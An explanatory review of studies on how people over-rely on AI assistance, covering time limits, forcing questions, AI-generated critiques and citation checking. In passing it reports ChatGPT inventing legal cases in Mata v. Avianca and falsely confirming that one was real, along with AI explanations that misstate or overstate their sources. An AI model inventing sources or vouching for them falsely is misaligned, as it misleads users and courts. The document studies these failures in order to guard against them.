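A 30-second wait suits a question with a short answer. For longer work, such as writing a report, a tool can block access to the AI for part of the session. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 people, who played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in return for an end to lawsuits. Participants wrote an essay explaining their decision. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including an official brochure on toxicity, a campaign pamphlet and a birthday interview with the company's founder.

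The researchers randomly gave participants 10 or 30 minutes. They also varied when participants could use a chatbot loaded with all seven documents: only in the first third of the session, throughout, only in the last third, or never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and comment on a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory.

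| | First third | Throughout | Last third | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

When people had 10 minutes to write, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end. Many in the late group had no time to use it, and 38% said they had used it little or not at all. When people had 30 minutes, those who started without it scored about a point higher.

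According to the abstract, early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time, but no two groups' essay scores differed significantly in the 30-minute sessions. The evidence is firmer that the effect of when people got the chatbot depended on how much time they had, which the researchers tested directly. Extra time raised scores by 3.9 points for people who got the chatbot late and 3.0 for those who never had it, but by only 1.2 for those who had it throughout and 0.7 for those who had it early.

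The early-access and late-access groups make a useful comparison because both had 20 minutes alone and 10 with the chatbot, in a different order. Most people with early access used the chatbot mainly to check facts or summarise documents, not to do the whole task. Yet they then produced hardly any more arguments of their own than people who had a third of the time. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first replies determined which documents and ideas people pursued. People with constant access also opened fewer documents while writing than people without it, 2.4 against 3.6, and remembered significantly fewer afterwards.

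The one benefit of late access over no access was a more balanced essay. With 30 minutes, both groups made about five valid arguments, but the average gap between the number for and against accepting the offer was 3.4 in the late group and 4.4 among people who worked alone throughout. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added points in its favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One asked the chatbot whether the city should accept, then put several of its "pros" into the essay in much the same words. Adding such points makes an essay more balanced, but it does not show that the writer weighed the other side.

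These results measure how many good points people make and give little evidence about whether people catch errors. The researchers' own testing found no case where the chatbot misreported a document, so participants had few wrong answers to reject. A tool that keeps the chatbot closed at first may suit someone writing an essay with a distant deadline but be a bad choice for a nurse with ten minutes left in her shift. Using AI advice in a hurry also has risks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that in about 7% of cases the advice led people into errors they would probably not have made alone. Time pressure did not make such errors detectably more common, but it seemed to make them worse.

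Answering first may also not help people notice that an AI has become less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with a system whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Half saw the AI's recommendation first, and half made their own diagnosis first. Only three physicians in each group mentioned the decline unprompted. When asked directly about changes in the system, 10 of the 24 who saw the AI first (41.7%) said they had noticed it becoming less reliable, compared with 8 of the 24 who answered first (33.3%). A difference of two physicians does not show that answering first did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

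The physicians who answered first also lost confidence in their own diagnoses as the AI got worse, although those diagnoses were no less accurate than before. A person who disagrees with an AI more and more often can conclude that the AI is getting worse or that their own judgement is. If someone later establishes the right answers, a tool that asks for the user's answer first could help by reporting how often the user and the AI were each correct.

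### Is it surprising that thinking helps?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, wrote on a statistics blog that studies like these had disappointed her. Her reaction was to ask, "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" If people are barely paying attention, almost any interruption will change what they do, so we learn little about how to support good judgement. In her view, the harder problems arise when people do think carefully but from mistaken beliefs. For example, a clerk who is wrongly sure that an hour is the correct wait will type it into the answer box and be pleased when the AI agrees.

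Hullman accepts that the problems are important and that stopping to think may have a large effect compared with other remedies. She also thinks researchers should credit the interruption for its effect, rather than a clever new explanation that happened to come with it. In what appears to be her own comment below the post, she proposes using forcing as a baseline. The effect of a simple interruption shows how much of the problem is inattention, and a more elaborate design has to beat it. Interrupting oneself is harder than it sounds, though, as another comment illustrates with the example of a 45-minute drive to work on autopilot.

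The 30-second wait in the meal experiment is close to this baseline, since it interrupts people without requiring them to do anything. Answering first did not reliably work better than waiting. We need a larger study to tell whether committing to an answer helps more than the pause alone. If the wait leaves overreliance at 48% and answering first would lower it to 40%, a study would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that each person judges three wrong answers and that those judgements correlate at 0.3, as in the earlier example.

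A forcing study is also more informative if researchers predict when the benefit should appear. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) argues that attempts to reduce overreliance have had mixed results partly because researchers concentrate on what people do and neglect how AI output enters their thinking. If answering first works because disagreement makes people curious, it should help only when their first answer differs from the AI's. If it works because people spend longer looking at the problem, it should also help some of those who began with the same mistake as the AI. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by recording first answers and giving a comparison group the same amount of time.

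Changed answers are weak evidence of better judgement, because a tool that made people reject suggestions at random would change them too. A study has to show that people got better at telling good suggestions from bad ones and, for a school, that they kept the skill. The meal experiment came close to measuring retained skill. Each participant used two designs in turn, so some people moved from a forcing design to plain explanations. Comparing their second block with that of people who had never used a forcing design would show whether the habit of looking at the plate first lasted even a few minutes, but the paper does not report that comparison.

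## Making people criticise the AI's answer

Answer-first designs and compulsory waits take effect before people see the AI's answer. A tool can also make people criticise the answer after it appears and before they accept it, much as a teacher might in an assignment. It can ask them to name an assumption behind the answer, say what would change if part of the answer changed, answer a question instead of reading a verdict, or respond to an objection that the AI has written.

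It helps to try all four on one draft, such as this one from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026). In one of its tasks, a researcher on a product team needs a short report on what users think of a productivity app. Many of the reviews complain that notes fail to sync and that recurring reminders vanish. But step 5 of the AI's six-step plan is to "emphasize commonly cited positives", and its draft describes a "largely positive user experience" with a few minor problems.

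| Demand | What the tool asks | A reply that exposes the error | A reply that gets past the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an assumption | What does step 5 take for granted? | That praise matters more to the team than complaints | That users wrote honest reviews |
| Say what would change | Which step is most critical, and what if it failed or changed? | Step 5: without it, the report would lead with syncing | Step 1: the report would have no themes |
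| Answer a question | If many users like the design, does it follow that they are satisfied? | No, some like the design but can't rely on the app | Yes |
| Respond to an objection | The draft plays down complaints about syncing. Keep it? | No, reread the reviews and rewrite it | Yes |

Ghosh and colleagues tested the first two demands. The wording of the other two and all the replies are illustrative. With the first two, the user has to notice step 5 herself. The question and the objection point her to the weak spot, but only because the AI picked the right one. If it had objected to the draft's length, the error would have remained. Asking for sources might not expose the error either, because real reviews support the praise.

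### Assumptions against what-ifs

Ghosh and colleagues recruited 214 people online and gave each five writing tasks in a session of about an hour. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for every task, and everyone saw the same ones. Three tasks contained one planted error each: an app report favoured praise, a summary of council minutes left out the follow-up actions that the brief required, and the plan for a news summary included irrelevant steps. The other two tasks, a library notice and an essay on importing prescription drugs, had no planted errors.

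The 60 people in the control group clicked "Proceed" after reading the draft. Another 45 answered assumption questions. They had to open at least one step of the plan and either choose from suggested assumptions or write their own. Another 50 answered what-if questions by picking the most critical step and describing in a few words what would happen if it failed or changed. The other 59 answered both kinds of question. Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error or correctly found nothing wrong.

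Overreliance was lowest with assumption questions and highest with what-if questions, and only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. Its effect size (Cramér's V) was 0.19, which for groups of this size means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. The difference between assumption questions and the "Proceed" button was not significant. The abstract's claim that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore relies on a comparison with the what-if group, which did worse than the control group. Underreliance was also lowest with assumption questions, though none of the differences in underreliance was significant, so there is no sign that the questions made people reject good drafts.

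The evidence for the one significant difference is also weaker than it looks. The published figures imply that the test treated 285 judgements, three from each of 95 people, as independent. If each person's judgements correlate at 0.3, as in earlier examples, correcting for this raises the p-value from 0.008 to about 0.07. If they correlate at 0.2, the corrected p-value is just below 0.05.

Uneven dropout is another concern. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation and attribute the unequal sizes to people leaving. If the groups started equal, at least a quarter of the assumption group left, and those who stayed may have been more patient than average. The questions probably didn't drive people away, though, because 59 people stayed in the group that answered both kinds.

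Like the other participants, the control group had to write feedback or enter "No feedback", and could earn a bonus for doing it well. The experiment therefore tested whether extra questions help people who already have a reason to look for faults. The questions might make more difference to an office worker who would otherwise click "accept", but the experiment didn't test this.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that analysing an argument suits the review of AI plans better than testing a hypothesis. But their two sets of questions also differed in how much they hinted at the errors. The argument questions came with assumptions that GPT-4o had suggested for each step. For step 5 of the app report, it suggested that highlighting positives matters most because it maintains the team's confidence, and that a balanced view is more persuasive. These suggestions gave anyone who opened the step a strong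 hint about what was wrong with it. The what-if questions followed a fixed template and gave no such hints. A trial in which people had to write their own assumptions would show how much of the advantage came from the hints.

Neither kind of question is well suited to finding omissions. The plan for the council summary lacked a step, and questions about the listed steps don't direct people to a missing one. To find it, people have to compare the plan with the brief. The questions may have indirectly encouraged this comparison. In separate interviews with 12 people, both kinds of question prompted participants to return to the plan or the source material, including some who had barely looked at them. One participant had skimmed the app report and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumption question led this person to notice that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in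 the file.

The helpfulness ratings for assumption and what-if questions did not differ significantly, so they don't support the abstract's claim that users found what-if questions more helpful. People who answered both kinds found the questions more helpful than people who answered only one kind did. Six of the 12 interviewees preferred assumption questions and four preferred what-if questions.

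### A model that reverses the result

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between tasks. This handles repeated judgements better, but the results contradict the rest of the paper. In this model, people who answered assumption questions had 0.45 times the control group's odds of judging correctly (95% interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken at face value, this means the questions made people's judgement considerably worse.

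| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Accuracy in the model, as published | Accuracy if the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption questions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both kinds | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| "Proceed" button | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if questions | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The model ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results. Its accuracy estimates are also higher for the tasks with planted errors, where raw accuracy was lower, and lower for people who score high on open-minded thinking. All of this would make sense if the researchers had accidentally coded wrong judgements as 1 and correct ones as 0. In one appendix passage, they interpret the low figure for assumption questions as fewer incorrect judgements, which fits that explanation. But they don't mention a coding error, and elsewhere they repeat that the assumption group was less accurate.

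If the coding is reversed, the assumption questions roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgement (1 ÷ 0.45 = 2.2), which is better evidence that they beat no forcing than the paper's raw comparisons. However, the appendix gives a p-value of 0.002 for that comparison in one place and 0.33 in another. Correcting for comparisons among four groups wouldn't explain the difference, because it would raise 0.002 only to about 0.01. Finding out which figure is right would require rerunning the analysis on the original data.

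The experiment gives moderate evidence that assumption questions with suggested answers lead to less overreliance than what-if questions. It doesn't establish that the assumption questions work better than a "Proceed" button. The researchers also didn't test people after taking the questions away, so we don't know whether they retained any skill.

### Letting the AI raise the doubts

An AI that suggests assumptions already does part of the critical work, and some tools have the AI do more. Danry and colleagues at MIT studied an AI that phrases its explanations as questions. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) gives the form of these questions as "If [reason], does it follow that [decision]?" and reports that they helped people detect logically flawed claims better than explanations phrased as statements did.

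A question like this draws attention to whether a reason supports a conclusion. It works well on the app report, where liking a design is a poor reason to conclude that users are satisfied. It would help less with the diabetes pamphlet. A nurse might read, "If a patient has just treated a low sugar reading, does it follow that she should wait an hour to test again?" Unless the nurse knows the right interval or looks it up, the question is no easier to answer than the original sentence was to check.

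In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) built a tool based on Sarkar's idea of the AI as provocateur. They had 24 people draw up shortlists with an AI that suggested factors for ranking the items. For some participants, each factor came with a "provocation", a critique of at most two sentences about the factor's limitations, risks or biases. If the AI proposed ranking job applicants by years of experience, for example, the provocation might be that this penalises people who took time off to raise children.

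Drosos and colleagues report that provocations can prompt critical thinking, including thinking about one's own thinking. People's experience of provocations depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, whether they could act on the criticism, and how responsible they felt for the result. The researchers studied what provocations are like to use, so their findings are not evidence that the shortlists improved. If the groups were equal in size, each had 12 people, enough to reliably detect only a very large improvement.

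Shortlists are also hard to mark because they have no single right answer. The researchers worry that people who follow the same AI will produce increasingly similar work, even when none of it is wrong. Measures of overreliance don't capture this similarity. A fairer test of provocations might check whether people who see them choose more varied factors, and whether experts who don't know which tool produced each shortlist think the choices are well justified.

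Provocations may work better if they draw on knowledge of the subject, as von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*. One of the two tools they describe, ArtBot, discusses paintings and might ask whether a viewer's interpretation changes after learning that the artist worked during a revolution. The other, Privy, helps people who build AI products plan for privacy risks, partly by making them judge how relevant and severe each risk is. Both tools give more help only after users contribute their own thoughts.

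The paper draws on observations and comments from small user studies, with 13 people for ArtBot and 12 for each of two versions of Privy. It does not compare performance, which the teams assessed in earlier papers, for example by having privacy experts judge the documents Privy's users produced. Von Davier and colleagues speculate that a generic prompt such as "Why?" would have led to less reflection.

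Their observations about expertise are more useful to a buyer. People who knew the subject well sometimes found the provocations redundant or condescending, while novices sometimes treated the tools as experts and may have given their suggestions too much weight.

### Examining one's own reasoning

Tian and colleagues argue that most of these tools make people examine the AI's reasoning but not their own. The tools' questions follow a line of thought that the AI has chosen. A "devil's advocate", an AI that argues against the person's decision, usually takes its arguments from its own analysis of the task. Suppose the researcher with the app reviews believes that users forgive unreliable software if it looks good. She will probably agree with the AI's draft, and questions about its plan may never reveal her belief. A few recent systems do ask people for their reasons, but Tian and colleagues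 object that these systems use the answers mainly to reveal disagreements or to give general feedback.

Their alternative, AI-Assisted Critical Thinking (AACT), criticises the person's argument. In their experiment, participants predicted whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. They selected the features that had led them to their answer, such as living area or overall condition, and stated their confidence. A statistical model trained on past sales then estimated the probability of the person's answer, given only the features that the person had selected. It repeated the calculation with one feature added or removed:

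change = *P*(person's answer | selected features plus one more) − *P*(person's answer | selected features)

If adding a feature changed the probability by more than 4 percentage points, the system treated the argument as incomplete. If removing a selected feature raised the probability by more than 4 points, it treated that feature as unreliable. It also looked for the strongest argument for a different answer.

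In the paper's example, a person is 76% sure that a house sold for a high price because of its living area and good condition. The system asks how this would change if the person also considered the three bedrooms, and the person says it would rise by 3 points. The person sees the model's estimate, a rise of 11 points, only after answering, and then sees the figure from past sales, a rise of 2.5 points. The sales records support the person's estimate more than the model's. Showing these records lets people check the criticism, which they could not do with a provocation alone.

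Tian and colleagues tested AACT with 402 people, each of whom judged 20 houses. One group had no AI. The other groups judged five houses alone, ten with AI help and five more alone. One of these groups got a plain recommendation with an explanation, another got a list of evidence for and against each price category, and the third used AACT. The model was right about 80% of the houses. The table compares plain recommendations with AACT, and its last row is calculated from the other two.

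| | Plain recommendation | AACT |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Underreliance | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Discernment | 12.8 points | 17.6 points |

Both changes in reliance were significant, but they largely offset each other. For every hundred houses, AACT would stop people from agreeing with a wrong prediction about 2.5 times and lead them to disagree with a right one 6.3 times. That is worthwhile only if agreeing with a wrong prediction is about two and a half times as harmful as disagreeing with a right one. People with a plain recommendation or a list of evidence were more accurate than people with no AI. AACT users' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of any other group.

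Much of the fall in overreliance could also have come from AACT hiding the model's prediction, rather than from better thinking. Tian and colleagues counted AACT users as overreliant if their final answer matched a wrong prediction they had never seen. Comparing AACT users with the no-AI group on the same predictions would help to settle this, but the paper reports reliance only for the three groups with AI help. Each person's ten assisted houses also included only two with wrong predictions, so individual scores are coarse.

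The final five houses were a rare test of whether people retained any skill, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they had improved. Five houses are too few to detect a small gain, since one more correct answer raises a person's score by 20 points. Still, these results don't suggest that criticising people's arguments taught them to judge houses better.

Users also found AACT more demanding, rating its mental demand at 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for plain recommendations. Of the 102 who gave a usable opinion, 75 would have preferred a plain recommendation and 22 preferred AACT. Some complained of too much information, and others said AACT made them doubt themselves. Overreliance fell only among people who knew something about the housing market, were very familiar with AI, or had a degree. These subgroup results came from many comparisons, so they need replication,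 but they fit the earlier evidence that demanding tools help some users much more than others.

Tian and colleagues are right that people can examine an AI's reasoning without questioning their own, but their solution is hard to apply to ordinary writing. A house has a short list of features and thousands of past sales to compare it with, whereas a patient pamphlet or a summary of app reviews has neither.

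### When the criticism is wrong

Objections from an AI matter most to people who don't know the subject. A clerk who has never heard of the fifteen-minute rule will not think to question an hour's wait, but might check the guideline if the AI asked whether the wait was too long.

Machine-written criticism can contain mistakes. In the Ghosh experiment, one of the suggested assumptions for the app report mentions a "300-word limit", although the brief sets no limit. GPT-4o had instructions to include a distractor in each question, so the mistake may have been deliberate, but participants could choose it without anyone correcting them.

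The worry that people will accept criticism passively also has some support. Drosos and colleagues mention earlier research in which a chatbot helped researchers write more critical statements about the risks of their work, but could also give them a false sense of having done their duty.

A second AI that raises objections helps only if people can tell the sound objections from the unsound ones, which takes the same kind of judgement they needed to check the answer themselves. If the first AI is right 95% of the time, and the second objects to right and wrong answers at the same rates as person B rejected them in the earlier example, it will raise 3 sound objections and 9.5 unsound ones per hundred answers. A user who accepts every objection will reject more than three right answers for each error caught. If users notice that most objections are unfounded, they may start to dismiss them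 all, and will then miss every error.

Using the same model to write both the answer and the critique could make the critique less reliable, since the model may miss the mistakes it tends to make. A trial of such a tool should therefore include some right answers with unsound objections and some wrong answers with no objection. Otherwise, a user who simply accepts the critique every time could look like a careful thinker.

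## Making people attach sources and open them

A clerk who can't judge an objection to the one-hour wait can still look up the wait, which is why it helps to require citations. But software can check that someone has attached a source much more easily than it can check that they have read it.

### How to check one claim

The steps are the same whether the AI supplied the source or the person has to find one.

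1. Isolate the claim. Write down a single statement, keeping words such as "all", "can" and "never".
2. Find the source. Open the document itself, not a search result or an AI's summary of it.
3. Find the passage that bears on the claim, and read the sentences around it.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim as worded. Check that it covers the same people, the same amounts and the same degree of certainty.
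5. Look for independent confirmation from a source that did its own work and isn't repeating the first.
6. Accept the claim, weaken it to what the passage supports, or drop it.

A citation can fail in four ways, and different steps expose them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Failure | Example from a diabetes pamphlet | Step that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The AI cites a guideline that the hospital never issued | Finding the source |
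| The source exists but does not support the claim | The guideline is real but covers high blood sugar, not low | Finding the passage |
| The source supports a weaker claim | The guideline tells patients on insulin to test before driving, and the draft tells all patients to | Comparing the wording |
| The source is unreliable | A shop that sells glucose tablets recommends waiting an hour | Looking for independent confirmation |

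Software can catch many invented sources by looking them up. A source that supports only a weaker version of the claim is harder to catch, because the document is real, covers the right subject and uses many of the same words.

A single citation can fail in more than one way. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked people to assess an AI's verdicts on real claims, each with two short excerpts as evidence. Sun, one of the study's authors, reproduces the excerpts in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The AI rated the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics as true, with 73% certainty. But one of the excerpts includes the words "not all tea bags", so it supports only a weaker claim. It also comes from a company that sells plastic-free tea bags and has an interest in making other brands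 sound dangerous.

It is easy to count a source as independent confirmation when it may not be. Another claim was that 86% of Americans and 82% of gun owners support background checks for all gun buyers. One excerpt cites a poll with those figures and a separate Quinnipiac University poll in which 87% of gun owners agreed, confirming the support among gun owners. The other excerpt mentions only that Democrats in Iowa refer to "a poll" showing overwhelming support, which could be a poll already cited. The AI's explanation still included it as further support.

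### A quotation that lost its other half

One claim in the study was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever generating the energy that went into building it. The AI rated this claim false, with 31% certainty.

The first excerpt is a fact-check of a social media meme that attributed the statement to Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian professor. According to the fact-check, the meme left out part of the passage it quoted. The full passage says that a badly placed windmill may never repay the energy used to build it, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The second excerpt says that analysis does not show that making turbines takes more energy than they produce over their working lives.

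Applying the steps to this claim gives a less tidy answer than "false":

- **The claim:** It has two readings. Taken literally, "could" means that some windmills might never repay the energy, but people who see the meme will probably think it means windmills in general.
- **The source:** Neither excerpt is the original. The fact-check describes the missing text, so a careful reader would look for the text itself.
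- **The passage:** The half that the meme left out changes the meaning of the half it kept.
- **The wording:** The full passage supports the literal reading and contradicts the general one.
- **Confirmation:** The second excerpt gives no figures or method, and the researchers withheld the names of sources, so readers couldn't tell whether it was independent. A study that measured the energy used and produced by real turbines would be better.
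- **The decision:** Weaken the claim. A windmill on a poor site may never repay the energy used to build it, but one on a good site can do so within about three years.

In the experiment, "false" counted as the correct verdict. That verdict is right for the meme's general message but doubtful for the sentence as worded, so a participant who asked for more research had a good reason.

Some participants also saw an AI-written explanation of the verdict, which contained two mistakes. It presented the fact-checker's description of the missing text as the original quote, in quotation marks. It also said the second excerpt "confirms" that turbines produce more energy than they take to build, when the excerpt says only that analysis doesn't show the opposite. Someone who read the explanation but not the excerpts would have missed both mistakes.

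### What a link does before anyone opens it

Many AI systems now attach links to their answers without being asked. In a preregistered experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) tested how such links affect trust, using a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some saw the answers with references and others without, and everyone rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they were.

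References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Trust rose just as much when the references were broken, invalid or invented as when they were accurate, and it rose more among people with less education. The experiment varied the references but not the truth of the answers, so it doesn't show how many false answers people would accept because of a link. But it is good evidence that people treat a link as a mark of quality without checking where it leads.

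In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations came from other people's unrelated questions. Trust averaged 7.73 out of 10 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The published test treats the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If a person's ratings correlate at 0.3, as in earlier examples, the difference between citations and no citations is still significant (p of about 0.02).

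The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that trust rose even when the citations were random. In the paper's statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of 0.13 that could easily be due to chance. The only direct comparison of random citations with none covers answers whose citations people had checked, and it showed no significant difference. Even the "valid" citations were just the top Google results for the text of the answer, and nobody established that they supported it.

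The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on whether people notice bad citations, possibly because an address taken from a stranger's question looks out of place, while an invented reference can look plausible. An AI's mistakes will usually be plausible, so Li and Aral's result is more worrying for a buyer.

People didn't check most of the cited answers. Ding and colleagues recorded a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address. Even by this generous standard, people checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, though 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. They had less trust in the answers they checked, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search more also clicked more, and spent less time evaluating the results. We therefore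 can't tell from a record of clicks whether a user was sceptical, curious or just following the link to read more.

Trust ratings also differ from reliance. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. That experiment's researchers had chosen sources that contained correct information, so people who opened one could find the mistake. Others may have recognised a reputable source and doubted that it would support the answer. The experiment didn't test what happens when an AI chooses its own sources and some of them are bad.

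The failure rate of AI citations depends on the model, the subject and whether the system searches the web, and it can change whenever a supplier updates the model. A buyer can measure it by taking a random sample of citations from real work and recording which of the four failures, if any, each one has. If 10 out of 100 fail, the true rate is probably between 6% and 17%. That is precise enough to decide whether to check every citation, but not to compare two similar products.

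### Evidence one click away

Following a link takes people away from their task, so Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen. They recruited 208 people online and gave each person eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and was wrong about four of them. Participants saw the verdict and the AI's certainty, and could click to reveal two excerpts of evidence. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, with five minutes for each claim.

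One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated in words.

| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both excerpts for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
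| Discernment | 37 points | 39 points | 37 points |

Overall, 64% of participants opened both excerpts for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links 10% to 28% of the time, and only about 7% of the time for some health questions. The gap is wider than it looks, because opening every excerpt is a stricter standard than clicking on one link. Convenience probably explains part of the gap, but these participants also knew that their job was to assess an AI, and each claim came with evidence short enough to read in a minute or two.

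People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence but didn't reliably change how often they used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. The explanations quoted the evidence, so some people may have got what they needed without opening it. Every group had evidence, so the experiment can't show whether having it improves judgement. Testing that would require a group with the same AI verdicts but no evidence.

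The evidence also didn't stop people from responding to the AI's certainty, which was a misleading signal. The researchers chose claims so that the AI was wrong just as often when its certainty was high as when it was low, but participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

Because source names were missing, participants looked for other signs of quality, and several treated statistics as a mark of credibility. A forced citation step that shows only the passage could encourage this habit. Showing who published the passage as well would be safer, though people might then judge it by a familiar name without reading it.

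Sun also reports that participants agreed with the AI on 50% of the trials where they said they had used the evidence, compared with 64% of the others. This is a correlation, and people may have turned to the evidence because the AI's verdict already looked wrong. The analysis also doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so the lower agreement could reflect better judgement or just more suspicion.

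Trust in the AI was weakly correlated with using the evidence less. The paper also reports that people who trusted the AI more followed it more, but it gives a negative correlation between trust and following the AI in each of the three groups. The group averages are too close together for both results to be right, so it is better to disregard both.

In the pilot sessions, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false. The first three participants often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. Since the researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, they changed the question to whether to use its verdict, and added the time limit. A tool meant to get people to read sources might do better to ask "Is this true?" than "Do you accept the AI's answer?" Three people are too few to establish that, but it would be easy to test.

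The main experiment also gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. Participants took about 30 minutes for eight claims, including instructions and questionnaires, or at most 3.7 minutes per claim. If an AI made one error in every 20 claims, a person working at that speed would need up to 75 minutes of checking per error. Participants declined to use 64% of the wrong verdicts, so catching each error would take nearly two hours. They would also send about eight right answers for more research for every wrong one. In ordinary work, people also have to find the passages, which the experiment supplied.

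No participant had to attach a source or mark the passage that supported a claim, so the experiment doesn't test that requirement. A direct test could give one group optional excerpts and require another group to highlight the relevant words and choose between "supports the claim", "supports a weaker claim" and "does not support it". The test should include right answers with bad citations as well as wrong answers with plausible ones. Otherwise, people could score well by judging the citation without considering the claim.

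### When lawyers have to vouch for their citations

Courts have required lawyers to cite earlier cases in support of their legal arguments since long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it applies however the lawyer found the case.

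In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and his firm filed a brief that cited cases that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered that it was. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed extracts that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The lawyers had supplied both a source and a supporting passage, which is all that many forced citation tools would require, but they had not found the decisions anywhere outside the chatbot. A tool can prevent this by accepting only passages from documents it has retrieved itself from a trusted collection, such as a legal database or a hospital's own guidelines.

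Some judges have added requirements about AI. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing, or that a person had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. His rule specifies the check more precisely than Rule 11 does. But a lawyer can sign the certificate as carelessly as the brief, so it doesn't prove that anyone checked the text.

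Courts in several countries still find invented cases in filings, so these duties and penalties have not ended the problem. The number of reported cases doesn't show whether the problem has become rarer as a share of AI-assisted filings, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Judges and opposing lawyers also look harder for invented cases than they did in 2023, which would raise the number of reports even if lawyers had become more careful.

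Invented cases are also the easiest citation failure for a court to prove. If AI systems invent fewer of them, a larger share of the remaining errors will be real cases that do not support the argument, which someone can find only by reading the decision. The other side in a lawsuit has a reason to do that, but a patient reading a pamphlet usually lacks the training and time to check its sources.

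### Having the sources found, or finding them

A tool can collect evidence for people so they don't have to search for it. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checking system that does this and tested whether its benefits lasted. Althea retrieves information about a claim's source, existing fact-checks, evidence on parts of the claim, and arguments for and against it.

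The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first explored this material in a guided mode that asked for their own provisional judgement as they went, the second read a summary with a suggested verdict and its sources, and the third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group, who checked claims themselves with any websites or tools they would normally use. Ten days after the first session, participants judged claims without Althea, including five that none of them had seen before.

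| | Guided mode | Summary | Unrelated news | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 203 | 218 | 219 | 321 |
| Accuracy straight after the task | 84% | 84% | 59% | 73% |
| Accuracy after ten days, same claims | 58% | 58% | 49% | not tested |
| Accuracy after ten days, new claims | 59% | 61% | 61% | 77% |
| Returned after ten days | 75% | 71% | 67% | 46% |

Althea improved people's performance while they were using it by about 25 percentage points compared with reading unrelated news. But ten days later, people who had used it did no better on new claims than people who had read the news. The groups were randomised and most people in each returned, so this is fairly strong evidence that a single session with the tool did not build a skill. Much of the benefit had also disappeared on the claims they had already checked.

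Guided mode did not teach people more than a ready-made verdict did, although it might have been expected to. The paper describes this mode in one place as withholding the verdict and in another as giving it after people had reviewed the evidence. If most participants eventually saw a verdict, the two modes may have been more alike than their names suggest.

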